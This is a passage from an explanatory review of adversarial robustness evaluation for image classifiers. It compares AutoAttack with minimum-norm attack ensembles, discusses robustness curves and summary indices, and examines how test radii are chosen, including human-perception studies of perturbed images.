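On the 13 held-out models, the ensemble's average l2 optimality rose from 98.8% at 4,000 queries to 99.6% at 12,000, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. With either number of queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models. The pool that defines 100% contains only minimum-norm attacks, but this doesn't bias the comparison. Both scores for a model have the same denominator, so the attack whose curve has the smaller area always scores higher.

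The area under AutoAttack's robust accuracy curve is only an estimate. Each AutoAttack run gives the robust accuracy at one radius, so the curve for each model consists of ten points joined by straight lines. Where the true curve falls steeply and then levels off, a straight line lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Where the curve bends the other way, AutoAttack looks stronger than it is.

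The comparison at the standard radii, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, needs no interpolation. There the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models at every size, and at 12,000 queries they lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points on average. The table shows four of these models and, in the first row, one that helped to choose the ensembles. Each bears the name of the first author of the paper that introduced it:

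| Model | Trained against | AutoAttack | AutoAttack's mean queries | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade (CIFAR-10) | l2 | 77.1% | 7,566 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Cui (CIFAR-10) | l∞ | 70.9% | 6,983 | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| Gowal (CIFAR-10) | l∞ | 64.2% | 6,338 | 63.4% | 62.7% |
| Singh (ImageNet) | l∞ | 31.6% | 3,231 | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz (ImageNet) | l∞ | 20.3% | 2,204 | 16.8% | 15.5% |

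For the last model, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% with AutoAttack to 15.5% with the ensemble. Every error the ensemble found is a real adversarial input inside the ball, so a test with AutoAttack alone would have wrongly counted the balls around at least 48 of the 1,000 images as containing no adversarial inputs.

The average improvement of 1.5 points combines a mean of 0.7 points on the eight held-out CIFAR-10 models with a mean of 2.9 on the five ImageNet models. None of these 13 models was trained specifically against l2 attacks. Four CIFAR-10 models in the group used to choose the ensembles were, and on these AutoAttack and the 12,000-query ensemble agree to within 0.1 points. The evidence that AutoAttack misses l2 errors therefore comes from models trained against other kinds of perturbation, and Croce and Hein's l2 tests included no such models.

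The advantage also doesn't extend to every norm. Under l∞, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard radius on only 5 of the 13 held-out models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The pool consists of white-box gradient attacks, which need access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that its attacks can't reliably test models that hide their gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for that purpose.

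### Queries on the images that matter

On every model in the table, AutoAttack used fewer queries on average than the 12,000-query ensemble, and on the two ImageNet models it also used fewer than the smallest ensemble. These averages are misleading because AutoAttack stops on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, while the ensembles use all their queries on every image. Across the 30 models, AutoAttack's average query count rises almost linearly with robust accuracy, which implies a few hundred queries for an image on which it succeeds and about 9,700 for one on which it fails.

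AutoAttack used about 9,700 queries on each image where it missed an error, because these images are all survivors. On the Rodríguez-Muñoz model, the smallest ensemble found errors on at least 35 of these images with 4,000 queries per image. A larger query budget can't explain that result, although it may explain part of the further gain at 12,000 queries.

A more likely explanation is how the two tests divide their queries. AutoAttack gives more than half of its 9,700 queries to Square Attack, which added nothing on Croce and Hein's six l2 models. That leaves about 4,700 for the gradient attacks, close to the smallest ensemble's total. AutoAttack divides these among 19 runs of 100 iterations, while the smallest ensemble gives ALMA alone 500 steps. The longer runs may matter, because Liang and colleagues found that AutoAttack's iteration limit often stops a run too early.

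### Formulation, computation and diversity

The ensembles in the 2026 result differ from AutoAttack in several ways besides the minimum-norm formulation, including the length of the runs, the algorithms, and the use of 17 models to decide where the queries should go. The result therefore doesn't show that the formulation itself is better. A cleaner test would compare Auto-PGD with APGDmin, using the same loss, starting points and number of queries.

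AttackBench comes closer to isolating the formulation because it gives every attack the same query limit. DDN and Auto-PGD tie there, although each is ahead by at least seven points on one of the models. In AutoAttack, FAB and targeted Auto-PGD both get nine targets and 100 iterations per target. On Croce and Hein's l2 models, targeted Auto-PGD, the ball-constrained attack, was ahead by at most 0.3 points. In both comparisons the algorithms differ as well as the formulations, but neither result suggests that the formulation alone has a large effect.

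In an earlier comparison, Liang and colleagues kept the formulation fixed and changed the solver. They estimated minimum l2 distances for 88 CIFAR-10 images with FAB and with PyGRANSO, the general solver from the previous section. The mean distance was 1.02 for FAB and 1.00 for PyGRANSO. The mean difference of 0.019 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.027, so the solvers performed about equally on average.

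The two attacks often disagree on individual images. The standard deviation of the difference between their distances was 0.25, a quarter of the mean distance. When two attacks return different distances for an image, the larger one cannot be the minimum. Two attacks with nearly equal averages can therefore both be well above ε* on many images, and keeping the smaller distance for each image corrects some of these errors.

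Pooling helps with ball-constrained searches too. Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD and PyGRANSO with both main losses. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, robust accuracy was 80.92% with Auto-PGD, 80.87% with PyGRANSO, and 80.77% when an image had to be classified correctly under both attacks. On the ImageNet subset at radius 4.7, the figures were 40.86%, 40.60% and 40.46%. The gains are small, probably because a fixed-radius test benefits only when the second solver finds an error that the first missed. A distance estimate also improves when both solvers succeed but the second finds a closer adversarial example.

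An ensemble can combine the two formulations. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes AutoAE, which builds ensembles from a pool of 11 attacks. The pool includes both versions of Auto-PGD as well as FAB, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack. AutoAE chooses the attacks and the number of iterations for each at a single radius, up to 1,000 iterations in total.

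The choice of formulation more clearly affects the compute needed for a whole robustness curve, which takes one minimum-norm run per image but a separate AutoAttack run for every radius.

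## How does the radius change a robustness score?

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images whose minimum distance exceeds ε. Enlarging the radius can lower this share but never raise it. Some models lose accuracy faster than others as the radius grows, so the ranking of two models may depend on the radius tested.

### From distances to a curve

Running a minimum-norm attack once on each image gives every distance and therefore the whole robustness curve, which is why Pintor and colleagues consider such attacks better suited to testing robustness. A ball-constrained test gives the height of the curve at a single radius. The curve must be at least that high at smaller radii and no higher at larger ones, but the test doesn't show how much the height differs.

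An attack that misses the nearest error distorts only part of the curve. If the nearest error for an image is at distance 0.4 and the attack finds one only at 0.6, the image wrongly counts as robust only at radii from 0.4 up to 0.6. A measured curve can therefore be too high at some radii but never too low.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the error against the radius instead of reporting it at one chosen radius. They also defined a margin curve, which counts an image only if a perturbation changes the model's prediction, so it counts no images at radius zero.

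Drawing the curve with a ball-constrained attack requires a search over radii. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) uses bisection, with 20 attack iterations at each radius when the attack can use the model's gradients and 10 when it transfers perturbations from another model.

### Two models that change places

Suppose that two models have these minimum distances on the same five images:

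| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Model B gets image 1 wrong without any attack. Counting the distances above each radius gives the robust accuracy:

| Radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 40% |
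| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |

Model A leads by 40 points at radius 0.5 and trails by 40 points at radius 1.2. A better attack wouldn't change this reversal, because the minimum adversarial distances are exact.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse in any pattern as the radius changes. Given two sets of radii with none in common, they construct data and two classifiers so that one is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other is more robust at every radius in the second. A robustness curve never rises as the radius grows, but two curves can still cross many times. For example, a model with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 50% at three increasing radii beats one with 80%, 70% and 40% at the first and third radii but not at the second.

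They also found crossings between real models. These are the robust accuracies of five small CIFAR-10 networks under l∞:

| Training method | Radius 1/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |
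| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four defences at the smallest radius and the worst at the largest. The l2 curves in the same study also cross several times. The developers optimised the networks for different threats, which may explain some of the reordering.

### Radii at which models look alike

At a very small radius, the balls around most correctly classified images contain no adversarial examples, so every model scores close to its accuracy on unaltered images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 95.5% of unaltered images correctly and 85.0% at l2 radius 0.5. The leaderboard's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, gives 94.8% and 0% for an undefended network. The gap between the two networks grows from less than one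 percentage point at radius zero to 85 points at 0.5.

Many defended networks do worse than the undefended one on unaltered images, so their curves cross its curve at some radius below 0.5. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (2023), suggest that one way to understand the well-known trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is that different models do best at different radii.

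At a very large radius, every model scores close to zero. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, two of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences score 0% and 0.9% at l2 radius 0.5 under the 12,000-query ensemble. On ImageNet at radius 3, four of the ten defences score between 1.0% and 3.4%. Two of these four, named after Wong and Salman, score 2.1% and 1.6%, a difference of five of the 1,000 test images.

### Rank changes among 20 defences

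*Adversarial Frontiers* ranked its defences with AutoAttack at ten radii to measure how much the radius affects a leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 under l2, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places. On ImageNet under l∞, all ten moved at least two.

Some of these large changes in rank reflect modest changes in score. The defences in fifth and tenth place at l2 radius 0.5 are only five points apart. The ten radii also cover most of the range of measured distances, including the ends, where many scores are close together.

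But one pair of defences changes order despite a large gap at radius 0.5. Under AutoAttack at that radius, Wang's model, trained against l∞ attacks, has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, while Maini's model, trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together, has 58.9%. At larger radii the curves cross and Maini's model has the higher robust accuracy, which a leaderboard at 0.5 doesn't show. Under l∞, *Adversarial Frontiers* found only one pair that crossed beyond the standard radius.

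Changing the norm can also reorder models. For a linear classifier with two classes, Göpfert and colleagues show that a different norm only stretches or compresses the curve, but by an amount that depends on the weights. The l2 distance is the score gap divided by the length of the weight vector w, while the l∞ distance is the same gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights. If their score gaps are the same, classifiers with w = (3, 4) and w = (5, 0) have identical l2 curves, but the l∞ distances of the second are 40% larger.

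### An index for the whole curve

*Adversarial Frontiers* proposes to rank models without choosing a radius, by means of a Defense Optimality Index. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each image, take the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieves. Together these distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best defence for that image.
2. Compute the area under each defence's robustness curve, up to the radius at which the imaginary model's curve reaches zero.
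3. Divide each area by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

For models A and B, the best distances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.3, which average 1.2. The area under each model's curve up to 2.3 equals its mean distance, which is 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. Dividing these means by 1.2 gives index values of 67% and 83%.

The index is thus the mean distance on a different scale, so it always ranks defences in the same order. But adding a model to the pool can change every value. For example, if we add a model C that has a distance of 3.6 on image 1 and gets the other four images wrong, the average of the best distances rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The index then falls to 44% for A and 56% for B, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same number. To keep values comparable over time, *Adversarial Frontiers* fixes its pool and publishes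 it.

The index also depends on the attack, because the distances it finds are upper bounds on the minimum distances. Under l2, raising the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 changed no CIFAR-10 value by more than 0.6 points and did not change the order.

The next table compares the index with robust accuracy at the standard radius for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences. Both columns come from the 12,000-query ensemble, which is why Wang's score is slightly below the AutoAttack figure.

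| Defence | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade | l2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Wang | l∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| Gowal | l∞ | 62.7% | 13 | 54.2% | 16 |
| Jiang | l1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

Jiang's model is eight points behind Wang's at radius 0.5, but its mean distance is about 24% larger, presumably because it holds up better at larger radii. The index also separates the two defences that scored 0% and 0.9%. Their index values are 1.5% and 14.4%, so one has nearly ten times the mean distance of the other. On ImageNet, Salman's model has an index of 30.5% and Wong's has 26.7%, which reverses the earlier order, where Wong's was ahead by five images.

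### What each summary hides

The index is one of several ways to reduce a set of distances to a single number. For models A and B, the choice of summary determines the winner:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 60% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 1.2 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Median distance | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| Mean distance | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |
| Area up to radius 1 | 0.80 | 0.62 | A |
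| Area up to radius 2.3 | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |

Accuracy at one radius depends only on whether each image's distance to its nearest adversarial example is above or below that radius. Increasing an image's distance from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score at 0.5, but increasing it from 0.51 to 5 has no effect. A training method can therefore raise the score by pushing the decision boundary just past the test radius. Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, where the l∞ robustness curves of models trained at radius 0.1 change slope at about 0.1, a change that can't be seen from the score at that radius alone.

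The median does not depend on how far the other distances are from it. Model B's median would still be 0.7 if the model also got image 2 wrong, or if the distances for images 4 and 5 were ten times larger.

The mean uses every distance, but a few very robust images can dominate it. Image 5 contributes almost half of model B's total. Real distances also vary widely. For the 88 CIFAR-10 images that Liang and colleagues measured with FAB under l2, the mean was 1.02, the median 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.71.

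Failed runs can distort the mean enough to reverse a comparison. FMN, for example, returns an infinite distance if it never finds an error. If this happened on image 5 for model B, keeping the value would make B's mean infinite. Leaving the image out would reduce B's mean to 0.675, below model A's 0.8.

Measuring the area only up to a fixed radius avoids infinite values, but the result then depends on the radius chosen. Model A has the larger area for any limit below 1.45, and model B for any limit above it. *Adversarial Frontiers* also points out that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small perturbations or large ones.

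Areas and means also include errors on unaltered images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* concludes that areas can't fairly compare models with different accuracy on these images, whereas *Adversarial Frontiers* uses areas to compare such models. Image 1 should count against model B when measuring how often the model will be wrong, but not when measuring how far the decision boundary lies from correctly classified images. Leaving it out raises B's mean distance to 1.25.

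A full curve avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't produce a ranking when two curves cross. It also doesn't show which images are vulnerable, and two models with the same curve may fail on different ones. The individual distances do show this, which is one reason Liang and colleagues prefer them to robust accuracy. They also argue that distances are more reliable because many perturbations in a ball can cause an error, while all the nearest errors have the same size. This argument is weaker, since an attack only has to find one of those perturbations to measure robust accuracy.

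### The case for a single radius

A score at one radius measures how many images the model gets right when an attacker can change each one by at most ε. If attackers can't exceed 0.5, model A is the better choice, and model B's larger distances are irrelevant. A mean distance doesn't correspond to any such attacker, but the area under the robust accuracy curve up to a fixed limit loosely does. Divided by the limit, that area is the average robust accuracy against an attacker whose ε is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the limit.

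A shared radius also makes results from different papers comparable. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) calls a fixed radius essential for fair comparison, because robust accuracy is so sensitive to the size of the perturbation. Results would be just as comparable if every paper used the same three radii, or plotted a curve over the same range of radii.

Testing at one radius can also take less computation, because the search can stop at the first error. On the CIFAR-10 defence that scores 0% under l2, AutoAttack used 195 queries per image on average, compared with at least 4,000 for the ensembles in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The advantage is smaller for more robust models and for testers who want several points on the curve.

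*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests a way to use fewer queries when comparing curves. A tester first runs the 4,000-query ensemble on a new defence. If the resulting curve is already below an established model's 12,000-query curve at every radius, more queries can only lower it further, so the tester can reject the new defence without running them. In an l∞ example, the tester can reject Maini's model in favour of Gowal's with a third of the queries. The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the established model's curve, which may also be too high.

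An attack tuned to one radius may be stronger at that radius than an attack chosen to do well across many. Under l∞, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 held-out models, but it matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard radius on only 5. According to *Adversarial Frontiers*, its attacks were chosen to do well over the whole curve, which can put them at a disadvantage at any particular point.

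### What benchmarks report now

Most published l2 results still use a single radius. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues rank CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. As of May 2026, the top entry, from 2023, scores 84.97%. The best score in late 2020 was 80.53%, and the two are directly comparable because the radius is the same.

The leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, aiming to show the best known robust accuracy. It generally excludes models that make random choices, run an optimisation loop to classify an image, or have mostly zero gradients, because standard attacks can overestimate their robustness. *Recent Releases of robustbench*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes, lists further leaderboards for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These cover l∞ attacks and common corruptions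 such as fog, but the notes mention no l2 leaderboard for either dataset.

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one radius, five for a few radii, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five were about randomised smoothing, which produces a certified radius for every image anyway. In July 2026, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* still used the standard radii for l2 and l∞, with AutoAttack as its main test.

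The benchmark that accompanies *Adversarial Frontiers*, also from July 2026, instead ranks 30 defences by the index under l2 and three other norms. Its attack ensembles are public so that others can add models. The paper also gives robust accuracy at the standard radii.

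## How should the radius be chosen?

Most l2 tests use a radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. These values are conventions, and none of the reasons researchers give for them justifies a particular number. The case for an upper limit is stronger, because a large enough ball contains images whose correct label differs from the original's, and a model that keeps its original answer on such an image is wrong.

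### The origin of 0.5 and 3

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used l2 radii of 0.314 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) described 0.5 as relatively standard for CIFAR-10. It scaled this radius up for larger images, roughly in proportion to √n, where n is the number of pixel values, and used 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet and 3 for full ImageNet.

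In that paper, these were training settings for models that generate and edit images, and the exact value mattered little. A CIFAR-10 model trained at radius 1 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5. The paper left to future work a more direct way of setting the radius, such as deriving it from a desired robust accuracy. In 2020 Croce and Hein used radii of 0.5 and 3 to test AutoAttack. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets and set no l2 radius for ImageNet.

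Scaling by √n makes sense if the larger image is an enlarged copy of the smaller one. Suppose we enlarge a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224, the usual input size for ImageNet models, by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. A change of 0.1 to one pixel value becomes a change of 0.1 to 49 values, so its l2 size grows by a factor of √49 = 7. If the model averages each block before classifying, its minimum distance grows by the same factor, and a test at radius 3.5 gives the same result as a test at 0.5 on the original. But ImageNet photographs contain finer detail than enlarged CIFAR-10 images and belong to a thousand classes, so the scaled radius may be easier or harder to withstand.

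### Average change per pixel value

A perturbation of size ε that changes all n pixel values equally changes each by ε/√n. Multiplying by 255 gives the change in brightness levels, which makes radii for different image sizes easier to compare:

| Data | Pixel values | l2 radius | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2018 value | 784 | 1.5 | 13.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 2018 value | 3,072 | 0.314 | 1.4/255 |
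| CIFAR-10, usual value | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 2018 value | 150,528 | 1 | 0.7/255 |
| ImageNet, usual value | 150,528 | 3 | 2.0/255 |

The usual radii, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, allow similar average changes. Using the same radius for both datasets would produce very different tests, because a radius of 0.5 allows an average change of only 0.3/255 on ImageNet, while a radius of 3 allows 13.8/255 on CIFAR-10.

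The average change (a root mean square, if the changes are unequal) does not show where the image changes. On ImageNet, a radius of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels white, because this changes nine values by 1 each, giving an l2 norm of √9 = 3. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 is only enough to turn one black pixel dark grey.

The conversion can also be used to compare radii across norms. A perturbation that changes every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, the usual l∞ radius, has an l2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 radius of 0.5. Much of the evidence on how people see attacked images comes from l∞ attacks, so it doesn't transfer directly to l2 tests at that radius.

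### Visibility

Liang and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the usual radii and suspect that they were chosen purely empirically. They discuss Croce and colleagues' reason for RobustBench's radii, that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. If this holds at 0.5, it also holds at 0.4 and 0.1, and it may hold at 0.6, so the condition can rule out radii that are too large but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use. *Adversarial Frontiers* also calls the single benchmark radius arbitrary.

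Many papers instead justify the radius on the grounds that the changes are invisible. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, uses the customary l∞ radius of 8/255 for most datasets but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a person looking closely could see even an 8/255 attack on a minority of images. The attack was comparable to a minor edit when measured with LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's internal features that is zero for identical images. The average distance was 0.067 for attacked images, 0.074 after cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 after saving as a nearly lossless JPEG.

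*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) set its limits for CIFAR-10 by eye. It treats l∞ changes as visible beyond 16/255 and the object as unrecognisable beyond 30/255. Between these limits, a person can see the perturbation and still name the object. A model that misclassifies such an image has made a real error, which a test limited to invisible perturbations would miss.

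Visibility is an especially poor guide for choosing an l2 radius because perturbations of the same size can look very different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give two ImageNet examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A perturbation of size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random perturbations of the same sizes are imperceptible.

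### Distances between classes

Another approach is to derive the radius from the data. Perfect robustness on a dataset is possible only at radii below D/2, where D is the distance between the closest two images with different labels. Below D/2, balls around images with different labels don't overlap, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known image gets every point in them right. At D/2, the balls around the closest pair share a midpoint, which no classifier can give both labels.

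This limit can be much too large, because a dataset contains only a few of the images that people could label. Two MNIST digits may be far apart, but a person with a pixel editor can turn either one into a digit of another class with a much smaller change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even a much larger collection of the same kind might not contain images like these edited digits.

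*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates how many images must lie close to a model's errors, given its error rate. For CIFAR-10, it found a region containing 5.1% of test images, with only 5.8% inside it or within an l2 distance of 0.49, and 6.6% inside it or within 0.98. If a model's errors all fell in such a region, its robust accuracy would be about 94% at radius 0.49 and 93% at 0.98. The best RobustBench model scores 85% at 0.5, so the spread of the images doesn't explain why models fail at that radius, or rule out a radius twice as large. But the calculation doesn't show that anyone could train a model whose errors fall in such a region.

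### Attackers and useful test scores

The attacker's abilities sometimes give the radius a clear meaning. In the PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues, for example, a radius of 10 meant ten added keywords. But an attacker who uploads an image can set every pixel to any value, so nothing technical limits the change to an l2 distance of 0.5. If a person checks the upload, the limit depends on what that person notices. If an attacker can only put a sticker on an object, the limit is on the area of the change, which an l2 ball describes badly. Croce and colleagues accept that robustness to small perturbations within such a ball is necessary but not sufficient.

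Some researchers choose a radius that gives informative scores. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) increases the radius until an undefended model's accuracy falls below 1%. On CIFAR-10, this gave l2 radii of 0.78 for one type of perturbation and 0.38 for another. The chosen radius depends on the model and the attack, since a stronger attack reduces accuracy to 1% at a smaller radius.

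*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) chooses its l1 radii to keep success rates away from zero and 100%, so that differences between attacks remain visible. The radii are 2 and 4 for undefended CIFAR-10 models, but 4 and 12 for two of the robust ones. On ImageNet they are 10 and 20 for undefended models, and 20 and 255 for a robust one. Choosing radii this way is sensible for comparing attacks, but it would be circular for comparing defences, because a more robust model would get a harder test.

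### When the correct answer changes

Let h be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign an image to a different class. If the radius ε is below h, every misclassified image in the ball that people can still label is a real error. If ε is h or more, the ball contains an image that should get a different label. A model can then pass the test on this ball only by misclassifying that image.

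Suppose a few strokes with a total l2 size of 2 turn a 3 into a 5, but the digit remains a clear 3 under evenly spread noise of size 6. A test at radius 1.9 can't detect a model that fails under noise of size 2.5, while a test at radius 3 can, but it also penalises a model for correctly reading the altered digit as a 5. No single radius avoids both problems. A distance that matches human judgement would, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people.

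Minimum-norm attacks have the same problem. A model with a true minimum distance of 4 for this digit would look more robust than one with a distance of 2, but it would also classify the 5 at distance 2 as a 3. This mistake raises the model's score if the results are summarised by the mean distance or the area under the whole robustness curve. These summaries therefore also need an upper limit on distance, even though they don't need a single test radius.

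Tramèr and colleagues tested how easily altering MNIST digits changes the labels people give them. For each of 100 digits, they looked for the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

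At an l∞ radius of 0.3, 21% of the digits changed label, and at 0.4, 37% did. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand, and at 0.4 people gave 88% of these a different label. In a separate test that limited the number of changed pixels, 55% of the digits changed label, and the successful attempts altered about 26 pixels on average.

One defended model provably classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any l∞ perturbation of size 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, its output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct, and for many of the altered digits that label is now wrong.

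These experiments don't give a limit for l2, and MNIST allows much larger changes than photographs do. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* says that l2 perturbations of 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Restricted ImageNet, nine and thirteen times the usual radii, are large enough to change an image's true class. The paper used these sizes to make changes visible, so it doesn't show how much smaller a class-changing perturbation could be.

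Small objects need the least change to erase. Altering m pixels by t in all three colours gives a change of l2 size t√(3m). If an object differs from its background by 0.4, a radius of 3 can paint over at most 18 pixels, which is less than 0.04% of an ImageNet image. If the difference is only 0.1, the same radius covers 300 pixels, a patch of about 17 by 17. The usual radius could therefore erase a small, faint object, but not one that fills much of the picture.

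### How people see attacked images

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how l2-bounded perturbations affect the way people classify images. They showed viewers perturbed ImageNet photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories. They had estimated that people's answers are stable under random perturbations with an l2 norm of up to about 30. Perturbations of that size optimised against an ordinary network also had very little effect on people.

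The result was very different when the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at l2 radius 3. At size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular wrong category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying how long the images were shown, from 100 to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

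Random noise is therefore a poor way to check whether labels are stable throughout a ball. Attacks on ordinary models aren't enough either, because their perturbations may not be meaningful to people. Attacks on robust models are more likely to produce changes that people recognise, so a radius that seemed safe for early models may become too large as defences improve. In this experiment, however, the effect occurred at size 30, ten times the usual ImageNet radius of 3, so it doesn't show that labels often change at 3.

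Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that attacks at a commonly used radius can change what an image appears to show. Their best CIFAR-10 model classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack at an l∞ radius of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the CIFAR-10 model got wrong. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

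In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%, because it classified 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 correctly. The original score understates how often the model is right on images whose labels are still correct.

The team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming people would correctly label all the images the model got right. Their projections from models of different sizes also levelled off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three people, all from the team. These three also mislabelled some of the same images before the attack, so perturbations didn't cause all of the roughly 10% of errors.

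A benchmark can't exclude one fixed set of ambiguous images for all models, because an attack produces a different perturbation for each model. An image that becomes ambiguous when one model is attacked may stay clear when another is. Removing it for both would discard a valid failure, and removing it for only one would give the two models different test sets. Reporting scores with and without the disputed images would show how much they affect the results.

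*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases at the same l∞ radius. The model it studies combines predictions made at several image resolutions. After one attack, both the model and most viewers identified a picture of a house as a road. Viewers also consistently identified an attacked picture of the sea as a mountain. The viewers, a lecture audience, chose from a limited set of classes, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model.

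Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust models on images that were not confined to a small ball. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be near 50% because anyone who agreed with one model disagreed with the other. The more informative result is that 17 other robust models matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

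The four main models were trained at an l∞ radius of 4/255. Keeping the right label inside such a ball evidently doesn't ensure that a model places the boundary between classes where people do, so a test at even a well-chosen radius covers only part of what people might mean by robustness.

### The radius used in training

Training raises a related problem, because each image has its own minimum distance. As the second section described, Ding and colleagues prove that training at a fixed radius raises a lower bound on this distance if the radius is smaller than the distance, and an upper bound if it is larger. An example with a single input value shows why. Suppose that after a nonnegative change δ, the true class leads its highest-scoring rival by 1 − δ. The minimum distance is then 1. Training adjusts the model to raise the smallest lead in the ball.

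At training radius 1, the smallest lead in the ball is 0. Any update that raises that lead above 0 removes every error from the ball, so the minimum distance must grow.

At radius 0.5, the smallest lead inside the ball is 0.5. An update that raises this lead keeps the ball free of errors, but the boundary could still move closer, from a distance of 1 to 0.6. The guarantee only keeps the distance above 0.5.

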